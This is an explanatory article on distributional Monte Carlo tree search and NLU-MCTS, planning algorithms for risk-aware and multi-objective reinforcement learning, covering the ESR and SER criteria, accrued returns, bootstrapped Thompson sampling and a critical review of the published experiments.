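# Conor F. Hayes's distributional Monte Carlo tree search for risk-aware and multi-objective reinforcement learning

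## What problem do these planning methods address?

Distributional Monte Carlo tree search (DMCTS) is a planning algorithm for cases where a person has to live with the result of a single run, as when a patient goes through one course of treatment. Conor F. Hayes, Mathieu Reymond, Diederik Roijers, Enda Howley and Patrick Mannion introduced it in 2021, and later added a simpler related algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search for nonlinear utility functions (NLU-MCTS). Both belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act from numerical rewards.

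Such a task is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and gives the agent a reward, which is a single number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of the rewards from one run, R = Σ γ^t r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. (The tasks in the Hayes papers all end after a limited number of steps, so the experiments don't use γ.) Because outcomes are partly random, one policy gives different returns on different runs, and the conventional aim is the highest average return. DMCTS and NLU-MCTS are planning methods because they start with a model of the probabilities and can simulate what might happen, whereas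 a learning agent has to discover the probabilities by trial.

A multi-objective Markov decision process differs from an ordinary one only in its reward, which is a vector with one number per objective. A commuter might care about time and money, and if driving is faster but the bus is cheaper, neither option is better on both. A utility function u makes the options comparable by turning each return vector into one number. The only general requirement on u is that more of one objective, with no less of any other, must not make the user worse off. The simplest u is a weighted sum, which is linear and reduces the problem to an ordinary one with a single reward. Many preferences are nonlinear, however, such as those of a user who needs a minimum amount of every objective. Some researchers dispute that vectors are needed at all, but Hayes's planning methods assume vector rewards and a user who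 can state u before planning starts.

### Averaging before or after

Once u is nonlinear, it matters whether the agent applies it to each run or to the average of all runs. The two choices have unhelpfully similar names:

- Expected scalarised returns (ESR): E[u(Σ γ^t r_t)], or E[u(R)] for short. Apply u to the return of each run, then average.
- Scalarised expected returns (SER): u(E[Σ γ^t r_t]), or u(E[R]). Average the returns first, then apply u.

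SER suits a user who cares about average results. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that processes many videos a day and wants good average power use, throughput and delay. ESR suits a patient whose treatment will either cure them or fail, because no patient ever experiences the average of those two outcomes, so its utility doesn't matter to them.

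The choice between SER and ESR depends on whether consequences attach to each run of a policy or to the total over many runs. The Hayes papers use a helpful shorthand, distinguishing policies that a user executes many times from policies that a user executes once, but an example in Hayes's doctoral thesis, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns* (2022), shows that the number of runs doesn't determine the choice. In the example, a power plant runs daily under pollution rules. If the rules cap emissions over a whole year, dirty days and clean days offset each other and SER is appropriate. If the city fines the plant for every day above a limit, ESR is appropriate. Even when a user will execute a policy only once, a planner simulates it many times beforehand.

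Most multi-objective research had focused on SER. Earlier work had shown that the choice of criterion can change the decision when there are several agents, and in his thesis Hayes set out to show that this can also happen with only one. He uses two lotteries with two objectives each. L1 returns (4, 3) or (2, 3), each with probability 0.5. L2 returns (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. The utility function is u = r1² + r2².

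ESR applies the utility function to each outcome and then averages the results. The outcomes of L1 have utilities of 16 + 9 = 25 and 4 + 9 = 13, which average to 19. Those of L2 have utilities of 10 and 104, which give an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 104 = 19.4. Under SER, the utility function is applied to the mean return, which is (3, 3) for L1, with a utility of 18, and (1.9, 2.9) for L2, with a utility of 3.61 + 8.41 = 12.02.

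| Criterion | L1 | L2 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESR, E[u(R)] | 19.0 | 19.4 | L2 |
| SER, u(E[R]) | 18.0 | 12.02 | L1 |

Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues had already used the same example, with the same numbers, in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021), a paper on what to compute when u is unknown.

With a sum of squares, ESR exceeds SER by the variance of the returns, summed over the objectives. This difference is 1 for L1 and 7.38 for L2, where nearly all of it comes from the rare 10. SER discards this spread because it averages the returns before applying u. A nonlinear u can make ESR and SER rank options differently, but it doesn't always. With square roots instead of squares, L1 scores higher than L2 under both criteria, by about 3.44 to 2.92 under ESR and 3.46 to 3.08 under SER.

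Both criteria are still in use, and *AETDICE* (2026), which presents a single framework for nonlinear multi-objective problems, treats them as the field's two central paradigms. Mertens and colleagues think the pair is incomplete. Their example is a small firm scheduling three workers over three tasks involving toxic substances. A large dose in one day does immediate harm, while the month's total and low exposure over years each do a different kind of harm. The first requires applying u at every step, the second requires ESR and the third requires SER. A responsible employer would want to optimise for all three together, but according to the paper, no established method does this. The Hayes planners address the middle timescale, a single complete run.

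### Risk as the shape of the utility function

The same methods also apply to problems with only one objective, where they represent an attitude to risk. *Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Decision Making with Distributional Monte Carlo Tree Search*, a workshop paper by Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a bet that is equally likely to win 40 or lose 20. Declining it brings a sure 10. Both choices have an expected return of 10, so an agent that maximises expected return has no reason to prefer either, but a person who would go into debt by losing 20 declines the bet.

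A concave u, one that flattens as the return grows, represents this caution. With u(x) = √(x + 20), where the 20 only keeps the root defined, the bet is worth half of √60, about 3.87, and the sure 10 is worth √30, about 5.48. A convex u, which steepens as the return grows, describes someone who likes to gamble. If u squares gains and gives losses a zero, the bet is worth 800 and the sure 10 only 100. Losses are set to zero because squaring them would give a loss of 20 a utility of 400. A linear u values the bet and the sure 10 equally, and economists call such a user risk-neutral.

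"Risk-aware" in the titles of these papers therefore means that the agent maximises expected utility, for whatever u the user supplies. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) identifies this as von Neumann and Morgenstern's criterion and places it among other objectives for reinforcement learning. Other work on risk optimises different quantities, such as conditional value-at-risk, the average over some worst fraction of outcomes. The Hayes planners do not optimise that, and their criterion does not guarantee a minimum result. In the lottery above, the ESR agent chooses L2 and gets a utility of 10 nine times out of ten, although L1 would have given it at least 13.

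### Why the agent must know what it has already received

Most algorithms for Markov decision processes rest on the Bellman equation, which breaks a long problem into single steps:

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and T is the probability of landing in state s′. The value of a state is the expected next reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. This works because returns are sums. The rewards already collected add the same amount to the return of every available action, so the agent can ignore them when choosing the best one.

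A nonlinear u takes that permission away. Write R⁻ for the accrued return, which is what the agent has already received in the current run, and R⁺ for the future return, from now to the end. The user's utility depends on their sum, the cumulative return, and in general

max E[u(R⁻ + R⁺)] ≠ u(R⁻) + max E[u(R⁺)]

where both maxima are over policies. With u(x) = x², for example, 3 now and 4 later are worth 49 together but only 25 if the agent squares them separately.

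Ignoring past rewards can lead an agent to choose the wrong action as well as miscalculate its total. Vamplew and Foale (2026) give a small example in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and leads to the same state either way. The agent then chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the run ends. Utility is the smaller of the two totals, which reflects a user who values fairness between the objectives. An agent that remembers its first reward can choose the other one and always finish with (4, 4), for a utility of 4. An agent that sees only the current state chooses wrongly half the time and gets a utility of 0 on those runs, so it averages 2, even if it randomises its choice.

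The workshop paper gives another example, from banking. Hayes and colleagues write that before the 2008 crash, many investment bankers had a guaranteed salary and a bonus that depended on their investment returns. A banker who was already at a loss could still earn the bonus only through increasingly risky trades. A banker with the same trades available who was already in profit would not have had this motive to take risks.

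The standard solution is to include the accrued return in the state, so that the agent treats "at the river with two pieces of wood" and "at the river with none" as different situations. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes this augmented state as a way to cope when the assumption of additive returns fails. However, it increases the number of situations to distinguish, and the agent must keep receiving rewards after training to track its accrued return. Vamplew and Foale note that this can be awkward for a robot trained with motion-capture sensors that will be unavailable once it is deployed. A model that predicts the average reward is a poor substitute. In their example, it would predict (2, 2) for the first step, which never happens, so the agent would not know its actual accrued return. An agent relying on that prediction should choose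 a path that always yields (3, 3) if one is available, although it would do better to gamble if it could observe its actual rewards.

The accrued return does not affect the best action when it is always the same on arrival at a given state, as in a fully deterministic environment, or when all the reward comes at the last step. It also has no effect when u is exponential. If u(R) = 1 − e^(−R), then u(R⁻ + R⁺) = 1 − e^(−R⁻)e^(−R⁺), so the accrued return R⁻ scales the term for the future return R⁺ by the same factor for every action and leaves their ranking unchanged. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012) reports that, for problems with non-negative rewards, there is always an optimal policy under exponential utilities that depends only on the current state. Both of Hayes's 2021 publications use 1 − e^(−r) for their risk-averse test. If the agent applies this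 function to the whole undiscounted return, the optimal action does not depend on the accrued return, so the test provides little evidence about the value of tracking it.

In the general case, tree search can avoid the Bellman equation. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) needs a model of the environment that it can sample. It simulates many futures from the current state and stores their results in a tree, whose branches represent the agent's possible actions and the chance events that may follow. The agent takes the action with the best stored average, then plans again from the next state. Each simulation runs to the end and so produces a complete future return, which the planner can add to the return already accrued before applying u once to the total. Expected Utility Policy Gradient (EUPG), a learning method that Roijers and two colleagues published in 2018, had already combined past and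 future rewards in this way. Ordinary MCTS averages future returns instead, so it still has the problem that u was meant to solve.

### The publication record

The work exists in four versions with important differences. The shortest, *Distributional Monte Carlo Tree Search for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues, 2021), is a three-page extended abstract for AAMAS 2021, the main conference on autonomous agents, held online that May. It presents DMCTS but not NLU-MCTS, with one investment task and one two-objective task, Fishwood.

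The longer paper for the Adaptive and Learning Agents (ALA) workshop, which the group posted online in February 2021, includes the bet and banker examples. It adds an electricity-dispatch problem, a variant of DMCTS for SER, and a submarine task to test that variant. The utility function in the dispatch problem is linear, so ESR and SER are equivalent there.

Hayes submitted his thesis at the University of Galway in October 2022. The chapter on known utility functions opens with the two lotteries and then presents both NLU-MCTS and DMCTS. The chapters after it cover different algorithms, for users whose utility function is unknown.

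The fullest account of the two planners is the 2023 article in *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. In its preprint, *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2022) add NLU-MCTS to the previously published work and study how one setting of DMCTS affects its speed and results. In the tests, they replace the exponential utility with a square and a square root, use a nonlinear utility for the dispatch problem, and add four more utility functions for Fishwood. They drop the SER variant and its submarine test.

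## How do the two algorithms choose an action?

NLU-MCTS and DMCTS build the same kind of tree, apply u at the same point and use the same rule for the final decision. They differ only in how they pick the next branch to simulate. In his thesis, Hayes presents DMCTS as a modification of NLU-MCTS, which is the easiest way to follow it.

### One planning iteration

The tree alternates between decision nodes, where the agent picks an action, and chance nodes, where the model of the environment produces a reward and a next state. The root is a decision node that represents the agent's real situation. The accrued return R⁻ stays fixed while the agent plans. Each iteration then simulates one way the rest of the run could go, in four phases:

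1. Selection. The agent moves down the tree from the root. At a decision node it picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound, and at a chance node it samples the model and follows the branch for that result. It stops at the first decision node that still has an untried action.
2. Expansion. The agent picks one of the untried actions at random and adds a chance node for it. It then samples the model once and adds a decision node for the result.
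3. Simulation. From the new decision node, the agent acts at random until the run ends. The tree does not store these random steps.
4. Backpropagation. The agent sums all the rewards from the simulated run to get the future return R⁺, computes u(R⁻ + R⁺), and uses this one number to update every chance node on the path.

Each chance node holds just a total utility v and a visit count N, and the update is

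v ← v + u(R⁻ + R⁺), N ← N + 1

so v/N is the average utility of the complete runs that went through that action.

The planner's steps can be followed by hand on Vamplew and Foale's fairness problem, which gives a chance reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) and then offers a choice between the same two. If the model first produces (4, 0), the planner adds a decision node for that result and finishes the run at random, perhaps with (0, 4). The cumulative return is then (4, 4), with a utility of 4, so the root's only chance node has v = 4 and N = 1. If the model produces (4, 0) again, the planner reaches the same decision node and tries one of its two actions, perhaps the one that gives another (4, 0). That run ends at (8, 0), with a utility of 0. The new chance node has v = 0 and N = 1, and the one at the root has v = 4 and N = 2. On a third visit to the decision node, the planner tries the other action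 and records a utility of 4. The stored averages at this node are then 0 and 4, and the higher one belongs to the correct action after a first reward of (4, 0).

### Which branch to simulate

A planner that always simulated the action with the best average so far could abandon a good action after one unlucky result. NLU-MCTS therefore adds a bonus for actions it has seldom tried:

UCB = v/N + C √(ln N_d / N)

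Here v and N belong to the action's chance node, N_d is the number of visits to the decision node above it, and C sets the size of the bonus. Hayes uses C = √2. Suppose the agent has visited a decision node ten times, trying action A eight times with an average utility of 2 and action B twice with an average of 1.5. A's score is 2 + 0.76 = 2.76 and B's is 1.5 + 1.52 = 3.02, so the planner simulates B next.

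After a set number of iterations, the agent ignores the bonus and chooses the action at the root with the highest v/N. In this example, that would be A if no more simulations followed. The agent then takes that action in the real environment, adds the real reward to R⁻ and plans again.

The constant C is hard to set because the bonus does not grow with the utilities. If every utility in the example were 100 times larger, the averages would be 200 and 150, but the bonuses would still be 0.76 and 1.52, so the planner would keep simulating A for a very long time. Users can express the same preferences on any scale, but a C that works on one scale may give almost no exploration on another.

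The averages also depend on the moves that follow the action in each simulation. An action that does well only with careful follow-up has a low average at first, because the planner follows it with random moves. Its average rises as the tree grows below it and the selection rule chooses more of the later moves. With few simulations, an action can therefore have the highest average only because poor later moves do it little harm.

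### Why each node has only one past

Adding R⁻ at the root is enough because the tree keeps runs with different rewards on separate branches. After sampling the model at a chance node, the planner looks for a child with the same observation and reward, and creates a new decision node if there is none. Each node therefore has exactly one history since the root and one accrued return, which is R⁻ plus the rewards along the path to it.

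If the planner matched on observations alone, both first rewards in the fairness problem would lead to the same decision node, where nothing would favor either action. With separate nodes, the planner learns which action to choose after each first reward.

Röpke, Roijers and colleagues show in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Objective Environments with a Distributional Critic* that an optimal policy never needs to remember more than the accrued reward, as part of a proof that the problem reduces to one with a single reward. NLU-MCTS distinguishes more histories than this requires. A reward of 1 followed by 0 can lead to the same state and total as a reward of 0 followed by 1, but the tree keeps the two histories separate, so the planner has to learn the best action twice. NLU-MCTS also needs rewards to repeat. If they vary continuously, nearly every sample creates a new decision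 node, and the planner rarely revisits one to improve its choices there.

### Replacing the bonus with a random draw

DMCTS keeps all of this but replaces the UCB rule with Thompson sampling. Hayes chose Thompson sampling because it had outperformed UCB in experiments on bandits, which are one-step problems where an agent repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, with unknown payoffs. He treats each decision node as a separate bandit.

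In Thompson sampling, the agent has a posterior, a probability distribution that represents its beliefs about each action's average payoff given the data so far. It draws one value per action from the posterior and picks the action with the highest draw. An action with an uncertain average sometimes gets a high draw, so the agent keeps testing it. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows and the agent picks inferior actions less and less often.

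The posterior can be hard to compute. It has a simple formula when payoffs are 0 or 1, but a nonlinear u can distort the distribution of returns so that no formula is available. DMCTS therefore uses the bootstrap, which recomputes an estimate on many random variations of the same data. According to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), the variation among these estimates reflects the sampling uncertainty of the original one, although the standard bootstrap leaves out the agent's prior beliefs.

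Resampling all past data at every step would be slow, so Eckles and Kaptein (2014), in *Thompson sampling with the online bootstrap*, kept J running estimates, called replicates. When a new observation arrived, they flipped a coin for each replicate and added the observation to it only if the coin came up heads. The time each update takes therefore depends on J, not on the amount of past data. In their simulations of bandits with 0-or-1 payoffs, this method with 1,000 replicates did about as well as exact Thompson sampling over a million choices.

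DMCTS puts J such replicates at every chance node. Replicate j has two numbers, α_j and β_j, both of which start at 1. When a simulated run passes through the node, the planner flips a coin for each replicate, and on heads it makes the update

α_j ← α_j + u(R⁻ + R⁺), β_j ← β_j + 1

During planning, DMCTS picks one replicate j at random for each available action. The ratio α_j/β_j is that replicate's estimate of the action's expected utility, and DMCTS follows the action with the highest ratio.

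In this example, a new chance node has J = 4. The first run through it has a utility of 3, and the coins land heads, tails, heads, tails. The second run has a utility of 0, and the coins land heads, heads, tails, tails.

| Replicate | Start | After utility 3 | After utility 0 | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (4, 2), estimate 2 | (4, 3) | 1.33 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1), estimate 1 | (1, 2) | 0.5 |
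| 3 | (1, 1) | (4, 2), estimate 2 | (4, 2) | 2 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | (1, 1), estimate 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |

Suppose a competing action has four replicates that all equal 1.2. Half the time, DMCTS draws 1.33 or 2 for the new action and so simulates it again. If the competing replicates all equaled 2.5 instead, the new action's draw would always be lower, and DMCTS would not simulate it again until further simulations lowered some of the competing estimates.

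Eckles and Kaptein identified this as the danger of a small J. They tested a ten-armed bandit in which the best arm paid out with probability 0.5 and the others with probability 0.4. With ten replicates, the method could get stuck on an inferior arm, while with larger values of J it behaved much more like exact Thompson sampling. More replicates take more time, and Hayes chose J = 100 for his main comparisons.

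The DMCTS pseudocode in the thesis mistakenly sets α and β to their starting values inside the selection routine, so a literal implementation would erase the data at every selection. The accompanying text makes clear that the planner should set these starting values only once, when it creates a node.

### The starting values matter

The (1, 1) start affects how much DMCTS explores. In *Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration*, Osband and Van Roy (2015) showed how exploration can fail without artificial starting data. In their simulation, one arm always gives a reward of 0.01, and the other gives 1 with probability 0.02 and otherwise nothing. The risky arm's average reward is twice as high. An agent that tries each arm once has a 98% chance of seeing rewards of 0.01 and 0. Every resampling of a single zero is also zero, so the agent never tries the better arm again. Adding artificial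 observations, drawn at random between 0 and 1, largely solved the problem.

In DMCTS, the starting values act like one imagined run with a utility of 1 in every replicate. This would work well in Osband and Van Roy's example. A replicate that has recorded only zeros stays above 0.01 until it has recorded 99 of them. That takes around 200 tries, because the coin flip discards about half the data, and by then there is a roughly 98% chance that the better arm has produced a reward at least once.

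If both payoffs were 1,000 times larger, however, an imagined utility of 1 would be far too small to help. The estimates for the safe arm would soon rise towards 10, while those for the better arm would most likely still be at 1 or below, so DMCTS would usually stop choosing the better arm. Hayes notes that a different starting α can increase early exploration without extra computation. The user therefore still has to consider the scale of u, even though DMCTS has no constant C.

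Eckles and Kaptein also used (1, 1), but their α counts successes and their β counts failures, so their estimate is α/(α + β) and starts at 0.5. In DMCTS, α is a sum of utilities and β is a count of runs, so the estimate starts at 1.

### Is a random draw better than a bonus?

Hayes gives a theoretical reason to expect Thompson sampling to do better than UCB. UCB's performance guarantee relies on pessimistic assumptions about payoffs. Tighter versions exist for payoffs with a known distribution, but the distribution is generally no longer known once a nonlinear u is applied. The bootstrap doesn't require a known distribution. Eckles and Kaptein found some evidence for this kind of robustness. When they gave eight arms different amounts of noise and used a model that wrongly assumed equal noise, bootstrap Thompson sampling earned more than standard Thompson sampling.

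This argument has limits. Osband and Van Roy describe Thompson sampling as a randomised approximation to a well-designed and well-tuned UCB method, so any advantage it has may depend on how badly the UCB method is tuned. Bandits are also simpler than trees, because the average payoff of a bandit arm normally stays the same, whereas the payoff of an action in a tree changes as the planner makes better choices further down. The replicates give early results from random play the same weight as later ones, so they can cluster tightly around an outdated average. The stored averages in NLU-MCTS have the same weakness.

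### What the distribution describes

Despite its name, distributional Monte Carlo tree search (DMCTS) does not learn how likely each outcome is, so it cannot tell a cautious agent how likely the bad ones are. Hayes's thesis shows this with a simple test. A bandit with one arm returns (1, 1) or (0, 0) with equal probability, and the utility function is u = r1r2, so the utility of a run is either 1 or 0. Hayes updated a set of 100 replicates 500 times and plotted their estimates along the way. The estimates ended up clustered around 0.5, even though no run has that utility.

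The uncertainty about the average narrowed in this test. In theory, the standard deviation of the replicates is roughly 0.5/√n after n updates, or about 0.18 after 8 updates and 0.02 after 500. A distribution of outcomes would have kept two equal peaks at 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, however much data arrived.

Later in the thesis Hayes defines two distributions that do describe outcomes, for use when the planner does not yet know u:

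| Distribution | What it describes | In the one-arm test |
|---|---|---|
| Return distribution | How likely each return vector is | (1, 1) and (0, 0), half each |
| Utility of the return distribution | How likely each utility is | 1 and 0, half each |
| Posterior in DMCTS | Which values of the expected utility are plausible | Narrows around 0.5 |

Röpke and colleagues draw the same distinction when they compare DMCTS with their own method, which does learn the distribution of vector returns. Their account is somewhat more credible because Roijers co-authored the work on both methods. In the 2021 extended abstract, Hayes and colleagues describe the posterior inconsistently, as being over the utility of the returns, their expected utility, or the expected returns. They also state that α/β equals the expected utility, which Hayes corrects to an approximation in the thesis.

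The distribution has no separate role in the final decision either. After planning, DMCTS takes the action with the highest average over all its collected data. Hayes describes this step only in words, so implementations could differ slightly. In the worked example with J = 4, the mean of the four estimates is 1.21, dividing the sum of the α values by the sum of the β values gives 1.25, and the plain average of the two utilities is 1.5. These differences shrink with more simulations, and none of the three calculations penalises an action for variable outcomes.

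Attitude to risk therefore enters only through u. With the cautious square-root utility, the replicates for the bet that wins 40 or loses 20 settle near 3.87 after enough simulations. This is below the 5.48 for the sure 10, so the agent declines the bet. With a linear u, it has no lasting preference between the two, however widely the bet's outcomes vary. During planning, DMCTS can even choose an action more often because its outcomes vary, since the variation spreads out the replicates and gives an action with a mediocre average more chances to win a draw. This does not harm a cautious user, because the runs are only simulated.

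Risk-aware planning therefore does not require the posterior. NLU-MCTS stores only a total and a count, yet it optimises the same criterion. Given enough simulations, the average utility of complete runs is all that an agent needs to maximise expected utility. In the 2021 extended abstract, however, Hayes and colleagues wrote that learning the posterior "is essential when optimising for risk-aware RL" and for ESR, because a distribution would let the agent exploit good outcomes and avoid bad ones. They repeated the claim on their conference poster that year.

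Hayes changed the argument in his thesis, where he writes that an algorithm for ESR must either maintain a distribution over returns or be able to sample from it. NLU-MCTS samples from it. He justifies the posterior in DMCTS by saying that he expects Thompson sampling to explore better. A stored distribution of returns would let a planner apply a new u if the user's preferences changed. DMCTS cannot do this because its replicates contain only sums of utilities computed with the old u.

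## What did the experiments show?

DMCTS outperformed the competing methods on investment, food-gathering and power-dispatch tasks, but some of those methods were unlikely to outperform it. The comparisons also differ between the 2021 and later papers.

### The baselines and the common design

The main competitor learns by trial rather than by tree search. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2018), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, introduced Expected Utility Policy Gradient (EUPG), which has a policy with adjustable parameters θ. The policy's inputs are the state, the accrued return and the time step t. After a run, EUPG changes θ to reduce the loss

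L(θ) = −Σ_t u(R⁻_t + R⁺_t) log π_θ(a | s, R⁻_t, t)

which makes the actions from high-utility runs more likely. Like the two planners, EUPG applies u to the cumulative return, so it optimises ESR. Its weakness is that, without discounting, the cumulative return is the same at every step of a run. A poor action in a lucky run therefore gets as much credit as a good one, and EUPG needs many runs to tell them apart.

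Hayes describes EUPG as the state of the art for ESR and the only multi-objective algorithm that could optimise it. However, the introduction to his thesis lists two others, both from 2021 and both involving co-authors of the planners. EUPG may also not have been a very strong baseline. *Multi-objective utility actor critic with utility critic for nonlinear utility function* (2025), which proposes a rival method, criticises EUPG for high variance and slow learning that often lead to suboptimal policies.

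The other main baseline is C51, a single-objective method that Bellemare and colleagues published in 2017. It did very well on Atari games. For each action, it learns a probability distribution over future returns, which it stores as 51 bins between a fixed minimum and maximum. It learns through a distributional version of the Bellman equation, which assumes that rewards add up. Hayes acknowledges that C51 was not designed for nonlinear utility functions.

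To make the comparison fairer, Hayes gave every algorithm the same number of simulated runs before each real action, two in both of the thesis's main tests. An episode is one real run of the task, so a 13-step episode required 26 simulated runs, and 10,000 such episodes required 260,000. Hayes averaged all results over 10 repetitions of each experiment.

Two simulations are very few for a tree search, only enough to try each of two actions once. The planners could work with so few because Hayes kept their search trees from one episode to the next. The stored results stay valid because only one history leads to each node, so each node has only one accrued return. Because Hayes reused the trees, the learning curves show how planners improve over thousands of real episodes, but not how well a planner would do with a new tree and a single episode. That case is closer to the situation of the patient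 with one course of treatment. A user with a good model could run the same simulations in advance, but Hayes did not test how many a new tree would need.

The same number of runs can also take different amounts of computing time, because DMCTS updates up to 100 replicates at every chance node on a path, whereas NLU-MCTS updates one total and one count.

### Tests that appeared only in 2021

In the 2021 investment task, from earlier work by Yun Shen and colleagues, the agent chooses which stocks to buy. Hayes and colleagues used the risk-averse utility 1 − e^(−r) and compared DMCTS with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. The best policy was to avoid all risk, which gave a utility of 0. DMCTS learned this policy consistently, while Q-learning struggled to learn a stable one.

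This utility function penalizes losses extremely heavily. A loss of 22 has a utility of about −3.6 billion, while no gain has a utility above 1. A rare loss can therefore dominate an average, which may explain Q-learning's difficulty. The experiment is also a weak test of a planner, because a program that refused every investment without calculating anything would get a perfect score.

In the 2023 article, the group compared only DMCTS and NLU-MCTS on this task, so the results can show which of the two planners does better, but not whether either beats an outside method. Hayes left the task out of his thesis.

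The workshop paper also reports a test of the SER variant of DMCTS on a task with a submarine, treasure and sharks. Under SER, a planner must average return vectors before applying u, so this test gives no evidence of how well DMCTS optimises ESR.

### Fishwood

Fishwood, which Roijers and colleagues designed, is a better test of whether an agent uses its accrued return. At each of 13 steps the agent is either at the river, where it has a 0.25 chance of catching a fish, or in the woods, where it has a 0.65 chance of finding a piece of wood. Cooking one fish takes two pieces of wood, so the utility is the number of cooked fish:

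u = min(fish, ⌊wood/2⌋)

The brackets mean rounding down. Three fish and five pieces of wood make two meals, with one fish and one piece of wood left over.

The best action depends on what the agent already has. With five steps left and two pieces of wood but no fish, it should go to the river. Hayes writes that this would ensure a utility of 1, but five tries, each with a 0.25 chance of success, produce at least one fish only 76% of the time. The river is still the better choice, because an agent that stayed in the woods would finish with no fish.

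If the agent can choose its location before every try, the best possible average score follows from the probabilities, though Hayes does not calculate it. The best rule is for the agent to gather two pieces of wood, fish until it catches one fish, and repeat. It never spends a step on something it can't use in its next meal, so it completes each meal as early as its luck allows. This rule averages about 1.54 meals. An agent that decides in advance how many steps to spend in each place can't react to what it has collected, and averages at most about 1.23 meals, with seven steps in the woods and six at the river. Tracking the accrued return raises the best average by about a quarter.

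In the thesis, DMCTS had the highest utility after 10,000 episodes, followed by NLU-MCTS and then EUPG. C51's results fluctuated throughout, and it never learned a consistent policy. The 2021 version of the test ran for 20,000 episodes and did not include NLU-MCTS. DMCTS again did better than EUPG, while C51 and Q-learning learned nothing useful.

C51 failed because Hayes applied the utility function u to each reward separately, and a single reward contains at most one fish or one piece of wood. Either one without the other is worth 0, so C51 received 0 whatever it did, and no learning method could have found a good policy from that. Hayes concludes from C51's performance that applying u to the cumulative return is crucial. This is correct for Fishwood, but the result doesn't show whether learning a distribution of returns is a good idea. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues have since built a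 distributional method that aims to maximize ESR under a nonlinear utility function, and they support it with a proof in *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*.

The comparison with EUPG is more informative because EUPG also takes the accrued return into account. Hayes attributes the planners' advantage to sample efficiency, meaning that tree search learns more from each simulated run. This is plausible for such a small task, which has only 455 possible combinations of step, fish and wood at the points where the agent has to act. With so few combinations, a program with the same model could also calculate the optimal policy exactly by working backwards from the last step. Comparing DMCTS with that policy would have shown how close it came to the optimum.

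### Four more utility functions

Hayes also ran DMCTS in Fishwood with four other utility functions, to show that it can handle many kinds of preferences. He reports that it converged to a good policy for each. In the table, f is the number of fish and w is the number of pieces of wood.

| Utility function | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| max(f/2, w/2) | Always gather wood |
| f/2 + w⁴ | Always gather wood |
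| f² + w² | Always gather wood |
| min(f/2, w/4) | Collect two pieces of wood per fish |

The right-hand column follows from the formulas and the probabilities, but is not in the thesis. The four functions are less varied as tests than they look. The first three all favour an agent that specialises, and wood is easier to get than fish, so the best policy for each is to stay in the woods, which an agent can do without knowing what it has collected. The fourth requires the same balance of fish and wood as the original function, differing only in scale and in not rounding down.

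To fit all four curves on one graph, Hayes rescaled each so that 0 was the lowest utility DMCTS obtained and 1 the highest. Each curve therefore reaches 1 at its best point even if the policy is poor. The curves can show that DMCTS improved and then levelled off, but not that it found a good policy. Hayes also ran no other algorithm for comparison.

### Power dispatch

In the largest task, ten generators supply a city with electricity for 24 hours. Nine are powered by fossil fuel and one by wind. The agent controls one of the fossil-fuel generators, and another is a slack generator, which makes up the difference between supply and demand. The three objectives are to reduce cost, emissions and penalties for breaking operating limits, such as the limit on how quickly a generator can change its output.

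The weather is predictable for the first 15 hours, and a storm lasts for the remaining nine. In each hour of the storm, the wind turbine has a 0.15 chance of producing 25% less power than planned and a 0.15 chance of producing 25% more. Otherwise, it produces the planned amount. Each hour has three possible results, so the storm can unfold in 3⁹ = 19,683 ways.

The 2021 workshop paper used a weighted sum as the utility function for this task, and DMCTS still beat the baselines. With a linear utility function, the agent loses nothing by ignoring its accrued return, so the baselines must have lost for some other reason. Possible reasons include poor settings, slow learning or the planners' direct use of the model. The result is evidence that DMCTS can plan well in a large problem, but not that nonlinear utilities need a special method. It also seems at odds with Hayes's later remark that C51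 would be expected to improve if the utility function were linear.

For the thesis and the 2023 article, Hayes changed the utility to the product of the three objectives, which is nonlinear. The values are negative because the goal is to reduce all three objectives, so closer to zero is better. Hayes ran each algorithm for 10,000 episodes, again with two simulated runs per step.

| Algorithm | Average final utility |
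|---|---|
| DMCTS | −1.54 × 10²¹ |
| EUPG | −1.75 × 10²¹ |
| NLU-MCTS | −1.80 × 10²¹ |

In power dispatch, DMCTS's final score was about 12% closer to zero than EUPG's. NLU-MCTS learned faster than EUPG but finished about 3% behind it. The abstract of the 2023 article states that both planners outperform the state of the art, which is true in Fishwood, but only DMCTS did so in power dispatch. Hayes's discussion gives only averages for the final scores, and with ten repetitions a 3% gap is not strong evidence that EUPG is better than NLU-MCTS, though it certainly doesn't support the claim that NLU-MCTS is better.

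The product also makes the scores hard to interpret. A day without violations has a total penalty of 0, so its product is 0, the best possible score, however expensive and dirty the electricity was. All three averages are far below 0, so the policies must still have broken some limits. A city would want to know whether a 12% better product came from lower costs, lower emissions, fewer violations or some mixture, but the product doesn't show this.

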